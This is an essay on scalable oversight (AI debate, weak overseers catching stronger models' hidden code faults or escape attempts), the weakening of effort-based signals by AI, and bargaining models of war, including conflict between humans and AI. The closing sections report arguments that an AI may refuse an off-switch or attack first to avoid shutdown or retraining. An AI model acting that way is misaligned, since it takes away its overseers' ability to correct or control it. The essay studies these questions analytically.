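Known answers are hard to prepare when the work is too long or difficult for anyone to judge directly. Theories of scalable oversight concern ways to supervise such work with limited human judgement. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In an early experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that received only six pixels of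 a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Debate saves human time because AI systems do the searching for errors. Suppose one system presents an argument of a million steps. Its opponent examines them all and points to one it says is wrong. The human judges only that step, and the opponent wins only if the step is wrong. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that in a debate of this kind, the number of questions people must answer does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest system also needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People answer questions only during training. Afterwards, users trust the first system's answer unless its opponent objects.

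Human judgements often vary, so the 2023 protocol also has a version for uncertain steps. For example, a system reviewing studies of caffeine and learning might leave one out and predict that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw. The number of judgements needed still does not grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with K², where K is how strongly the final answer depends on small errors in such estimates. With the constants in the written protocol, even K = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

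In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count everything the judge has to read, including the location of the disputed step. For a computation of a million elementary operations, it is enough for the judge to read 23 bits, and for a billion operations, 33 bits. These figures assume that both debaters can solve any problem.

Real debaters cannot always find the flaw in a false argument, which creates the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a dishonest system might claim that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so the system must be wrong about at least one range. To find out which, the honest opponent would have to factor the number, which could take longer than anyone can wait.

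*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the two systems repeat the process on that claim. A human judges only the last round. If one of ten claims is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover cannot reliably show that any estimate is wrong, so hiding the flaw no longer helps it.

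For this protection, the estimator needs computation that grows roughly with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step, so a thousandfold fall in the price of computing allows only about three more claims per step. The prover's argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. A conclusion based on two thirds of many studies is fairly stable because it still holds if a few are flawed. The protocol will reject a correct argument if the prover cannot find a stable way to present it. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

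Abundant computation makes it practical to write out very long arguments, search every step for mistakes, and give the honest system as much computing power as its opponent. It does not make intractable problems easy or unstable arguments stable. The 2023 result also requires an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and people still have to judge the disputed step correctly. A judge who is right about 99% of steps may do much worse in a debate, because the debaters choose which step to dispute. The 2023 paper leaves open how to handle judges who are consistently wrong about some questions.

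### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested oversight with four games played between language models of different strengths. They gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill as an overseer and as an opponent, and related these to its general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger in general ability. With that gap, people comparing answers from the two models would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

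| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate result is hardly better than if the judge tossed a coin, whereas random play would almost never win the other games. These figures are calculations by Engels and colleagues, not observed win rates. They apply to nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 41% of the time. Free computation would remove the expense of extra steps, but it would not raise these estimates, because the team already chose the number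 of steps that gave the best odds in each game.

Better overseers could raise these success rates, and so could tasks that favour the overseer. In debate, judges improved with general ability, but debaters hardly did. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved more at inserting faults than at finding them, mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended; their faults were no harder to detect. The games were simple, the models were playing assigned roles, and some were as old as GPT-4o, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

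They are still very far from the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. Even a small chance of failure adds up if developers have to repeat the process. If each round had a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one would fall to 50% after 69 rounds.

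## Signals that were believed because they took effort

People who have no time to check a piece of work often judge it by the effort it seems to have taken. An employer with sixty applications for one job favours applicants who have clearly read the job description, and a programmer takes a detailed bug report more seriously than a vague one. Machines can now produce such detail without that effort. How much the reader loses depends on why the detail was worth believing.

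### When only the able make the effort

In 1973, Michael Spence explained how effort can be informative even if it produces nothing useful. His example was education, but a job application works the same way. Suppose an employer cannot tell able programmers from less able ones, and an applicant gains 120 dollars from being thought able. Each paragraph on how to do this particular job takes an able applicant 20 dollars' worth of time to write. It takes a less able applicant 60 dollars' worth, because they need longer to understand the job.

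Let R be the reward, cA and cL the cost of a paragraph to able and less able applicants, and s the number of paragraphs the employer expects from an able one. Able applicants write them if cA · s is at most R, and less able applicants don't bother if cL · s is at least R. Only the able make the effort, then, if

R/cL ≤ s ≤ R/cA

In the example, this means between two and six paragraphs. If the employer expected one, everyone would write it, and if the employer expected seven, nobody would. The limit test gives these results:

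| Cost per paragraph, able and less able | Paragraphs that separate them | Least an able applicant must spend |
|---|---|---|
| $20 and $60 | 2 to 6 | $40 |
| $0.20 and $0.60 | 200 to 600 | $40 |
| $0.20 and $0.20 | No number does | – |

If the cost of writing a paragraph falls a hundredfold for both able and less able applicants, the signal still works and costs able applicants as much in total as before. This is a ratio result because it depends on the ratio of the two costs, not their level. But the signal now takes 200 paragraphs, and no employer will read that many. If the employer stops after five, less able applicants will start to imitate able ones as soon as a paragraph costs them less than 24 dollars, which takes a 60% fall in both costs. A limit on length therefore turns the ratio result into a level result. If the two costs become equal, any length that deters less able applicants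 also deters able ones.

Senders can also differ in what they stand to gain. If RA and RL are the rewards to a genuine sender and a pretender, and M is the largest signal that anyone can send or will read, the signal can separate them only if

RL/cL ≤ M and RL/cL < RA/cA

A signal fails if pretenders can profitably send the largest one possible, or one as large as genuine senders can.

When a signal fails, able applicants can lose or gain, depending on how common they are. In the example, an able applicant kept 80 dollars of the reward after spending 40 on writing. If employers can no longer tell applicants apart and half of them are able, everyone gets 60 dollars, so the able applicants lose. If four in five are able, everyone gets 96 dollars, and even the able applicants gain because they no longer have to prove their ability.

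AI may also help experts and novices by different amounts. Suppose a reader scores an expert's business pitch at 8 and a novice's at 5 when neither uses AI. If AI adds one point to the expert's pitch and three to the novice's, the gap shrinks to one point, which random variation can easily hide. If it adds three to the expert's and one to the novice's, the gap grows to five. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, reports both effects in experiments with job candidates and entrepreneurs. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. Among candidates and entrepreneurs from non-English-speaking countries, however, it helped experts considerably more than novices, and evaluators judged this group more accurately. A slightly larger benefit for experts would not have been enough to improve accuracy, because AI also helps some people more than others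 for reasons unrelated to expertise.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a market where signals that took effort had worked. On Freelancer.com, employers post small one-off jobs, and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it fitted the job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for fit. The site's click records showed how long most workers had spent on an application.

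Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer wrote proposals that fitted the job better and, if hired, were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers behaved as if they knew this, since a proposal one standard deviation better (a typical difference between proposals) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for 26 dollars less. Yet the signal depended on little effort, because the average worker spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal.

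From late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only 15 dollars, and better proposals no longer predicted five-star work, even though proposal scores varied more than before. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the number that employers seem to have considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

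AI may also have changed the jobs and the workers, so comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of losing the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated hiring without proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to ask for more money, so employers who choose mostly on price are less likely to hire them. Wages fall by 5%, which roughly compensates employers for hiring less able workers, and the combined loss to employers and workers is only about 1%. Employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight, so these figures estimate the effect of losing the signal completely rather than the effect by that year.

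### Bug reports, first false and then too many

Many software projects run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws. A report is worth sending if its chance of success p times the bounty B exceeds the cost c of preparing it, as in Herley's profit condition. With a bounty of 1,000 dollars and a day's work worth 300, only reports with more than a 30% chance are worth sending. If an AI system does the work for a dollar, any chance above one in 1,000 is enough. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, points out that projects could check reports properly when few unlikely ones were sent, and that they now bear the whole burden of false reports.

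The data-transfer program curl had this problem in 2025. Its bounty, which began in 2019, had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over 100,000 dollars. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but according to LWN this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Since Stenberg could not raise c, he lowered B by ending the bounty on 31 January 2026, saying he wanted to remove the incentive to send in made-up reports.

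The false reports stopped, but real ones took their place. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, and that the number of reports had doubled since 2025. Ending the bounty probably explains little of this recovery, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely cause, since they raise p as well as lower c.

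Reports now also tend to include a working demonstration of the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that producing one used to be a complicated part of the job and now takes "a prompt or two". A maintainer can run the demonstration, so it remains convincing however little effort it took. But it proves only that something goes wrong, not that the problem matters to anyone. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five real ones, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that described no bug, and one that was completely wrong, whose proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The project had recently narrowed its definition of a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the difference between 45 and five.

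curl's maintainers had about ten new reports a day to check during one week in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. The project now limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time. It also asks researchers to report less serious flaws in public so more people can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards for years, has paused. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) leaves open whether the cause was bad reports or more good ones than the program could afford.

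### Public comments on regulations

American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider the relevant points in them. A large number of comments also used to suggest that many people cared enough to write. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million comments from invented people. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says regulators discovered this only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so similar.

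AI removes that clue. Tax officials told the Government Accountability Office that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point (*Tax Regulations*, 2026). The officials cannot identify such comments, and they must consider every unique one, whether a person or AI wrote it. A rule on digital assets proposed in 2023 drew 44,821 comments, some from people who said they had used AI.

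So far the damage seems limited, at least in taxation. The officials said that they had enough staff at the time and that the flood of comments did not substantially delay the rule. Such floods can also happen without AI. A rule on clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates. But the problem has spread to other agencies. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering ways to screen out automated comments about energy projects.

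Screening out everything written with AI would also discard useful information. If an engineer points out that a proposed rule would shut down a safe plant, the agency can check the claim whether or not AI wrote the comment. Galdin and Silbert make a similar distinction between signals from people who want to persuade, which AI undermines, and messages from people who only want to inform, which AI can improve. Comments can still supply useful facts, even though their number has lost most of its value as evidence of public feeling.

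### Safety documents, threats and promises

A long, careful safety report was never good evidence of a careful company, because approval can be worth far more than the cost of faking the report. Suppose a careful company can write the report for $100,000 because it already has the test results, while a careless company would have to spend $1 million inventing consistent results. If approval is worth $10 million to either company, the careless one will still pay for the report. Cheaper writing therefore makes little difference to what a regulator can safely infer from such a report. Effort is informative about cover letters and bug reports because much less is at stake.

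Inventing a consistent set of test records used to take several people, any of whom might have revealed the fabrication. AI systems that can reason with little human effort remove this protection, because one person using them may be enough.

Liability separates the two companies much better. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident and a careless one has a 20% chance. If an accident carries a 100 million dollar penalty, the careful company expects to pay 1 million and the careless one 20 million, so only the careful one will seek an approval worth 10 million. Any penalty between 50 million and 1 billion dollars would have this effect, regardless of the cost of writing. But liability works only if the company can pay and someone can trace the accident to it. Telling the companies apart matters more to a regulator than telling workers apart does to an employer,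 who at least pays less when hiring a less able worker.

States have a similar problem getting a rival to believe a threat, because each has reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A state sinks costs by paying for something in advance, such as moving troops. It ties its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking.

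Suppose a state wants an island, and its rival will give the island up if convinced that the state would fight for it. The island is worth 10 billion dollars to a determined state and 1 billion to a half-hearted one. Spending 2 billion on moving troops proves determination, because a half-hearted state would be spending more than the island is worth to it. Both kinds of state pay the same for the troops, so the signal works only because they value the island differently. AI may make the planning cheaper, but the fuel, ships and soldiers' time still cost money. A sunk cost that consists mostly of reasoning, such as an elaborate war plan shown to the rival, stops proving determination once it falls below 1 billion.

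Tying hands does not depend on the cost of the message. If the rival has a 40% chance of calling a bluff, a half-hearted leader who bluffs has a 60% chance of gaining 1 billion and a 40% chance of suffering the penalty for backing down. Bluffing is a bad bet if that penalty exceeds 1.5 billion, even if the speech was free. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but this also makes war more likely. A company's promise to stop developing a system if it fails a safety test works in the same way. The promise is credible only if somebody would notice a breach and punish it. Cheap reasoning could help outsiders track such promises, but it could also help the company find excuses for breaking them.

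### Money, hardware and reputation

When evaluators trust prose less, they look for other evidence. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, demand for costlier information such as background checks rose by 6% to 9% when senders could use AI.

Money still works as a signal because reasoning can't create it, but spending it may only show that the sender is rich. A deposit is better because honest senders expect to get it back. Cohen suggests a deposit of about 100 dollars per bug report. If reporters lose it when they are wrong and earn a 1,000 dollar bounty when they are right, a report that costs a dollar to write is worth submitting only if it has at least a 9% chance of being right. Stenberg has so far rejected the related idea of charging a fee, because international payments and disputes would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away.

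Hardware is similar to money as a signal. A company that lends outside testers a thousand chips for a month gives up whatever else it could have done with them. A careless company with many chips could do the same, so the loan is stronger evidence of care if the testers can publish what they find.

A reputation takes time to build and can be lost. The programming project Node.js now requires a minimum reputation score from anyone reporting a flaw through the bounty platform HackerOne. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), newcomers have to contact the security team another way. But reputation is a poor substitute for effort as a signal where it only weakly predicts ability. On Freelancer.com, reputation and the other visible characteristics in the model explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

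### Whether cheap reading can repair the damage

AI reduces the effort of reading as much as the effort of writing, so perhaps readers can recover what they have lost. Bug reports offer some support for this. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes the third quarter of 2026 as its busiest on record, both for reports received and for reports processed, with a rising share of useful ones. AI agents now close clear-cut cases automatically, and reporters to bounty programmes have to prove their identity. Government agencies are trying something similar. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a rule. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, but people generally cannot see how an AI system reached its conclusion.

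Automated reading works best when the text contains something to check, such as a demonstration or a fact. If AI writes two applications from the job description alone, neither contains anything about the applicant, and even the best reader could only guess. The reader would have to gather new evidence, for example by examining all sixty applicants' earlier programs, which no employer had time for. Some evidence would also lose its value once applicants knew about it. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted good work after ChatGPT's release, but if the site showed employers this time, applicants could leave the page open.

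A hiring platform could test the idea by giving a random half of employers an AI reader that examines applicants' past work and questions them. Applicants would be free to use AI themselves. If the reader's rankings predicted good work at least as well as proposals did before ChatGPT, the reader would have made up for the loss. The trial would have to last long enough for applicants to learn what the reader rewards. Some employers would also have to hire applicants regardless of rank, so that the trial could measure how low-ranked applicants perform. Maintainers could reread a random sample of the bug reports that AI agents had closed. If a sample of 300 contained no real vulnerabilities, the agents would probably be wrongly closing fewer than one in 100.

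## War as a failure of bargaining

A war destroys lives, buildings and money before it settles who gets what. Two states that could foresee the result could agree on it in advance and avoid the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why leaders who weigh that damage sensibly might still fail to reach such a deal: each side has secrets and can gain by misrepresenting them, and neither can trust the other's promises when power is shifting. Easier reasoning may reduce the first problem, but it does not reduce the second and could make it worse.

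### The deals that beat fighting

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A wins with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. A can expect p − cA from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − cB. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share x with

p − cA < x < p + cB

If side A has a 60% chance of winning and the war costs each side 10% of the prize, any split that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both sides than fighting. The width of this range is the sum of the two sides' costs, cA + cB, so a deal exists whenever war costs anything. If machine planning and cheap drones cut each side's cost to 2%, the range would shrink to between 58% and 62% but would not disappear.

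The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy taking risks and that the states can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many disputes involve a truly indivisible prize, because states can pay each other or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

### Disagreement about strength

The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about p. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 75% and B puts A's chance at 50%. With the same costs, A wants at least 65% of the prize and B will concede at most 60%. In general, no deal is possible if A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than cA + cB.

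Two general staffs with the same facts may disagree about a war's likely outcome simply because wars are complicated. Fearon calls this bounded rationality and leaves it out of his theory, since perfect reasoners with the same information would reach the same estimate. The limit test has to include it, because this kind of disagreement should shrink when analysis takes little effort. It may also matter more than disagreement caused by private information. Fearon suspected this because he knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness during a crisis as a sign of military strength, as they should have if they thought the rival had secret strengths.

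Two governments can keep the peace if their estimates of how a war would turn out agree, even if both estimates are wrong. Governments that consult similar AI models will tend to make the same mistakes. The correlated errors that make AI judges a poor check on one another could therefore help prevent war, but only if leaders believe the analysis.

Secrets are harder to deal with. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not persuade Russia by announcing this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the war plan would have helped them defeat the plan.

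A hidden software flaw is an extreme case of an advantage that is lost when revealed. Suppose A has found a flaw in B's air defences that raises A's chance of winning a war from 60% to 85%, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A now wants at least 75% of the prize, but B still puts A's chance at 60% and will concede at most 70%. If A proves its strength by showing B the flaw, B will repair it and again concede at most 70%. A therefore does better by hiding the flaw and fighting, which is worth 75% on average. Cheap reasoning helps prevent this war only indirectly, by making B more likely to find the flaw first.

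What outsiders can observe also limits what analysis can reveal about a rival. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, satellite images give a fair idea of a country's data centres, but the algorithms running in them are much harder to identify from outside.

### Disagreement about resolve

States can agree about p and still fight, if one does not know how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose both accept that A would win 60% of the time and that war would cost A 10% of the prize. B's cost could be anything from 0% to 20%, and A considers every value equally likely. If A demands a share of 0.6 + z, B fights whenever its cost is below z, which happens with probability z/0.2. A can then expect

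(1 − z/0.2) · (0.6 + z) + (z/0.2) · 0.5

This is highest when z is 0.05, so A demands 65% and accepts a 25% risk of war. It could avoid all risk by demanding 60%, but would get less on average.

Better analysis can remove this risk well before it removes the uncertainty. If A can narrow B's cost to between 4% and 16%, its best demand is 64%, which B always accepts. But if A knew the cost exactly, it would always demand the most B would accept. B would then get 30% on average, compared with about 36% when A was guessing, so B has good reason to keep its exact cost hidden.

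B can't solve the problem by saying what it would fight for. However much it would lose in a war, it would claim that it would lose little, so A learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914, for example, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and German leaders dismissed this as bluster.

Analysts can study a government's budgets, speeches and past crises, but there may be no further fact about its resolve to find. If a leader has not yet decided whether to fight, a machine cannot uncover the decision. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that what finally starts a particular war is partly random. If so, better analysis would not let anyone predict each war, because rivals would already have bargained over everything that both could foresee.

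More knowledge can even eliminate deals that both sides would have accepted. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Two equally matched states that dislike risk might agree now to split a future prize equally. Once a forecast shows that one of them has a 90% chance of winning it, that state will want far more than half.

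### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

Fearon's other main explanation needs no secrets. Suppose the prize is an income that A and B divide every year, and each values next year's income at δ times this year's. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂ from next year on. War costs B a one-off amount c, measured in years of the whole income. A would like to promise B a generous share for ever, but once it is stronger it will demand more, and no court can stop it. The most it can credibly offer is all of this year's income. B does better by attacking now if

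δ · p₂ − p₁ > c · (1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9, the whole income stream is worth ten years' income. If c is one year's income and A has a 60% chance of winning, a war now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 years' income to B. The table shows how much A would have to give B this year to prevent an attack.

| Rise in A's chance of winning by next year | Share of this year's income B needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
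| None | 30% | Peace |
| 3 points | 57% | Peace |
| 7 points | 93% | Peace |
| 10 points | 120% | War |
| 30 points | 300% | War |

A could gain 30 points over ten years without a war by giving B more at the start. If A gained them in one year, nothing it could give B would prevent war. Machine negotiators that revise the deal every hour would hardly help, because war would still be unavoidable if A gained more than about 7 points a year.

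In this model, cheap reasoning makes war more likely in two ways. It can enlarge the yearly shift in power by speeding up one side's research and weapons design. It also helps the declining state predict the shift. A state that didn't notice its rival's growth would accept this year's deal, but one with an accurate forecast would attack. When the risk of war comes from disagreement about strength instead, better analysis makes war less likely.

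The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not it fears an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army and what it would let Russia demand in the Balkans, although Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself. A clearer case, from Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

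A rising state can sometimes avoid war by handing over part of what makes it stronger. European powers that gained territory often let their rivals gain some too. A country with a lead in AI could in principle share its models or computing power, but it would have to give up enough to slow the shift in power, and its rival would have to be able to check that it had.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If A wins 75% of the time when it attacks and 50% when it defends, the 25-point gap exceeds the 20 points the two sides together lose by fighting. Under any split, at least one side then prefers to attack. Fearon considers this case rare, but smaller advantages still narrow the range of stable deals. If machines make surprise attacks easier to plan but not easier to survive, the range will narrow further.

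### Agents that can read each other's code

AI systems might be able to make promises that states cannot. Suppose two agents can each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a way out, called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. In the related simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues, only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

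Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space would cause both to defect. It would be better for each program to predict what the other will do, but if each starts by simulating the other, neither finishes. To avoid this, each program can cooperate unconditionally 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, which is a negligible amount of computation when computing power is plentiful.

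Cheap computing does not let an agent verify that the program it is shown is the one that will run, or read a promise in an AI system's billions of numerical parameters. The same method can also support many other outcomes, including very unequal ones, so agents that can make binding promises still have to agree on what to promise.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examine when highly capable agents would still fight. They conclude that agents can avoid some conflicts if they can make credible commitments and disclose private information. Agents may lack these abilities because the computation is too hard, or because adopting the necessary technology early would put them at a disadvantage. Even agents with both abilities could fight if they fail to coordinate or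 prefer conflict.

The effect of such preferences is easy to work out in Fearon's model. If each side values a dollar lost by its rival as much as s dollars for itself, the width of the bargaining range becomes

(cA + cB) · (1 − s)/(1 + s)

The range in the original example shrinks from 20 points to about 7 when s is 0.5, and disappears when s is 1. The formula does not include how much effort reasoning takes, so smarter agents with these preferences would be no more peaceful.

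### The race to commit first

Failures to coordinate could become more likely when agents reason quickly. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to any threat it believes, unless giving in would invite too many other threats. It also threatens anyone it expects to give in. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window therefore wins.

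The outcome of this race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent that thinks carefully about its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, and then has to give way. Each agent therefore gains from committing before it has thought much, although both would be better off if both thought longer. This contradicts the usual assumption that more reasoning helps whoever does it.

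*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a fight leaves each side with 30 on average, and a system that has not locked in a demand accepts 40 from one that has. If neither locks in, they split the resource equally. In the mixed equilibrium, each locks in half the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases and each gets 45 on average. Faster reasoning does not change these odds, but faster verification would help, because a system that saw the other's demand in time would accept the 40.

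Agents could end up in such a fight even if both wanted to be fair. Suppose they have 100 units to share and the second can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 67 and the second 33. If the first agent has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they demand 117 units between them. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that adopt these rules to protect themselves against bullying, meet years later and end up at war.

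Intelligent agents can discourage bullying by sometimes refusing unfair demands. For example, an agent that considers 50 fair could accept a demand for 60 with probability slightly below 5/6. If refusal leaves both with nothing, the demander gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would do better to ask for 50. This works against an opponent that responds to incentives and has not yet committed to a demand. It does not prevent a fight with an opponent that committed earlier, and two agents with different ideas of fairness may each see the other as the bully.

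Kokotajlo also considers the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that an AI system could change its own code so that it couldn't back down, and might care less about its reputation. But his claims are tentative, and he isn't certain that the problem is serious.

Later work gives agents more options than a single rigid demand. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), agents can make commitments that depend on what the other does, or commit to a general principle first and settle the details later. They can also refuse to learn about a rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by committing early. Refusing is risky because the rival can do the same. DiGiovanni does not assume the agents will reach an equilibrium, so fast reasoning doesn't guarantee peace in this model.

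Another approach is to make failure less destructive, but this can backfire. If the agents in the example replaced war with a contest that left each of them 42 on average, both would always demand 60, and each would end up with 42 instead of 45. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this, because it is a change in bargaining strategies that leaves every side better off whatever their original strategies were. Here, the agents could bind themselves to make the same demands they would have made under the threat of war, and hold the milder contest only when those demands clash. Each would then get 48 on average. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe strategies that guarantee every agent at least its least preferred peaceful outcome, and argue that agents transparent enough to each other have their own reasons to adopt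 them. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make incompatible commitments before such an arrangement is in place.

### Humans and AI systems

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have different goals and roughly human-level power. The chances of victory would be hard to estimate, because test scores do not translate into them and no earlier war offers guidance. Power could also shift very fast. Some bargains would also change the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch, for example, becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so it has reason to refuse even if the rest of the deal is favorable. Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of what AI systems can do and a cap on how fast they improve. The table of yearly shifts shows why a cap could work, since the same total growth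 is much less dangerous when it is slow.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein had earlier proposed a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people who find that an AI system's goals conflict with their own will want to shut it down or retrain it, and that the system, expecting this, has reason to attack first. Salib told Transformer that an agent without cooperative options is left with uncooperative ones (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*). He and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Each side could then gain from trading with the other year after year, and would lose those future gains by attacking.

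Later models build economic dependence into the game itself. The payoffs below are illustrative, with humanity's first.

| Economic dependence | Both attack | Only humans attack | Only the AI attacks | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |
| Moderate | 500 and 500 | 3,000 and 0 | 0 and 4,000 | 3,500 and 3,500 |
| Deep | 500 and 500 | 2,000 and 0 | 0 and 3,000 | 4,000 and 4,000 |

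With no dependence, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With moderate dependence, humans would prefer peace if they could count on it, but the AI system still gains by attacking, so both attack. Peace is stable only with deep dependence, and even then mutual attack is also stable. In that case, humans do better to stay peaceful if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80%, and the AI system does better to stay peaceful if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 67%.

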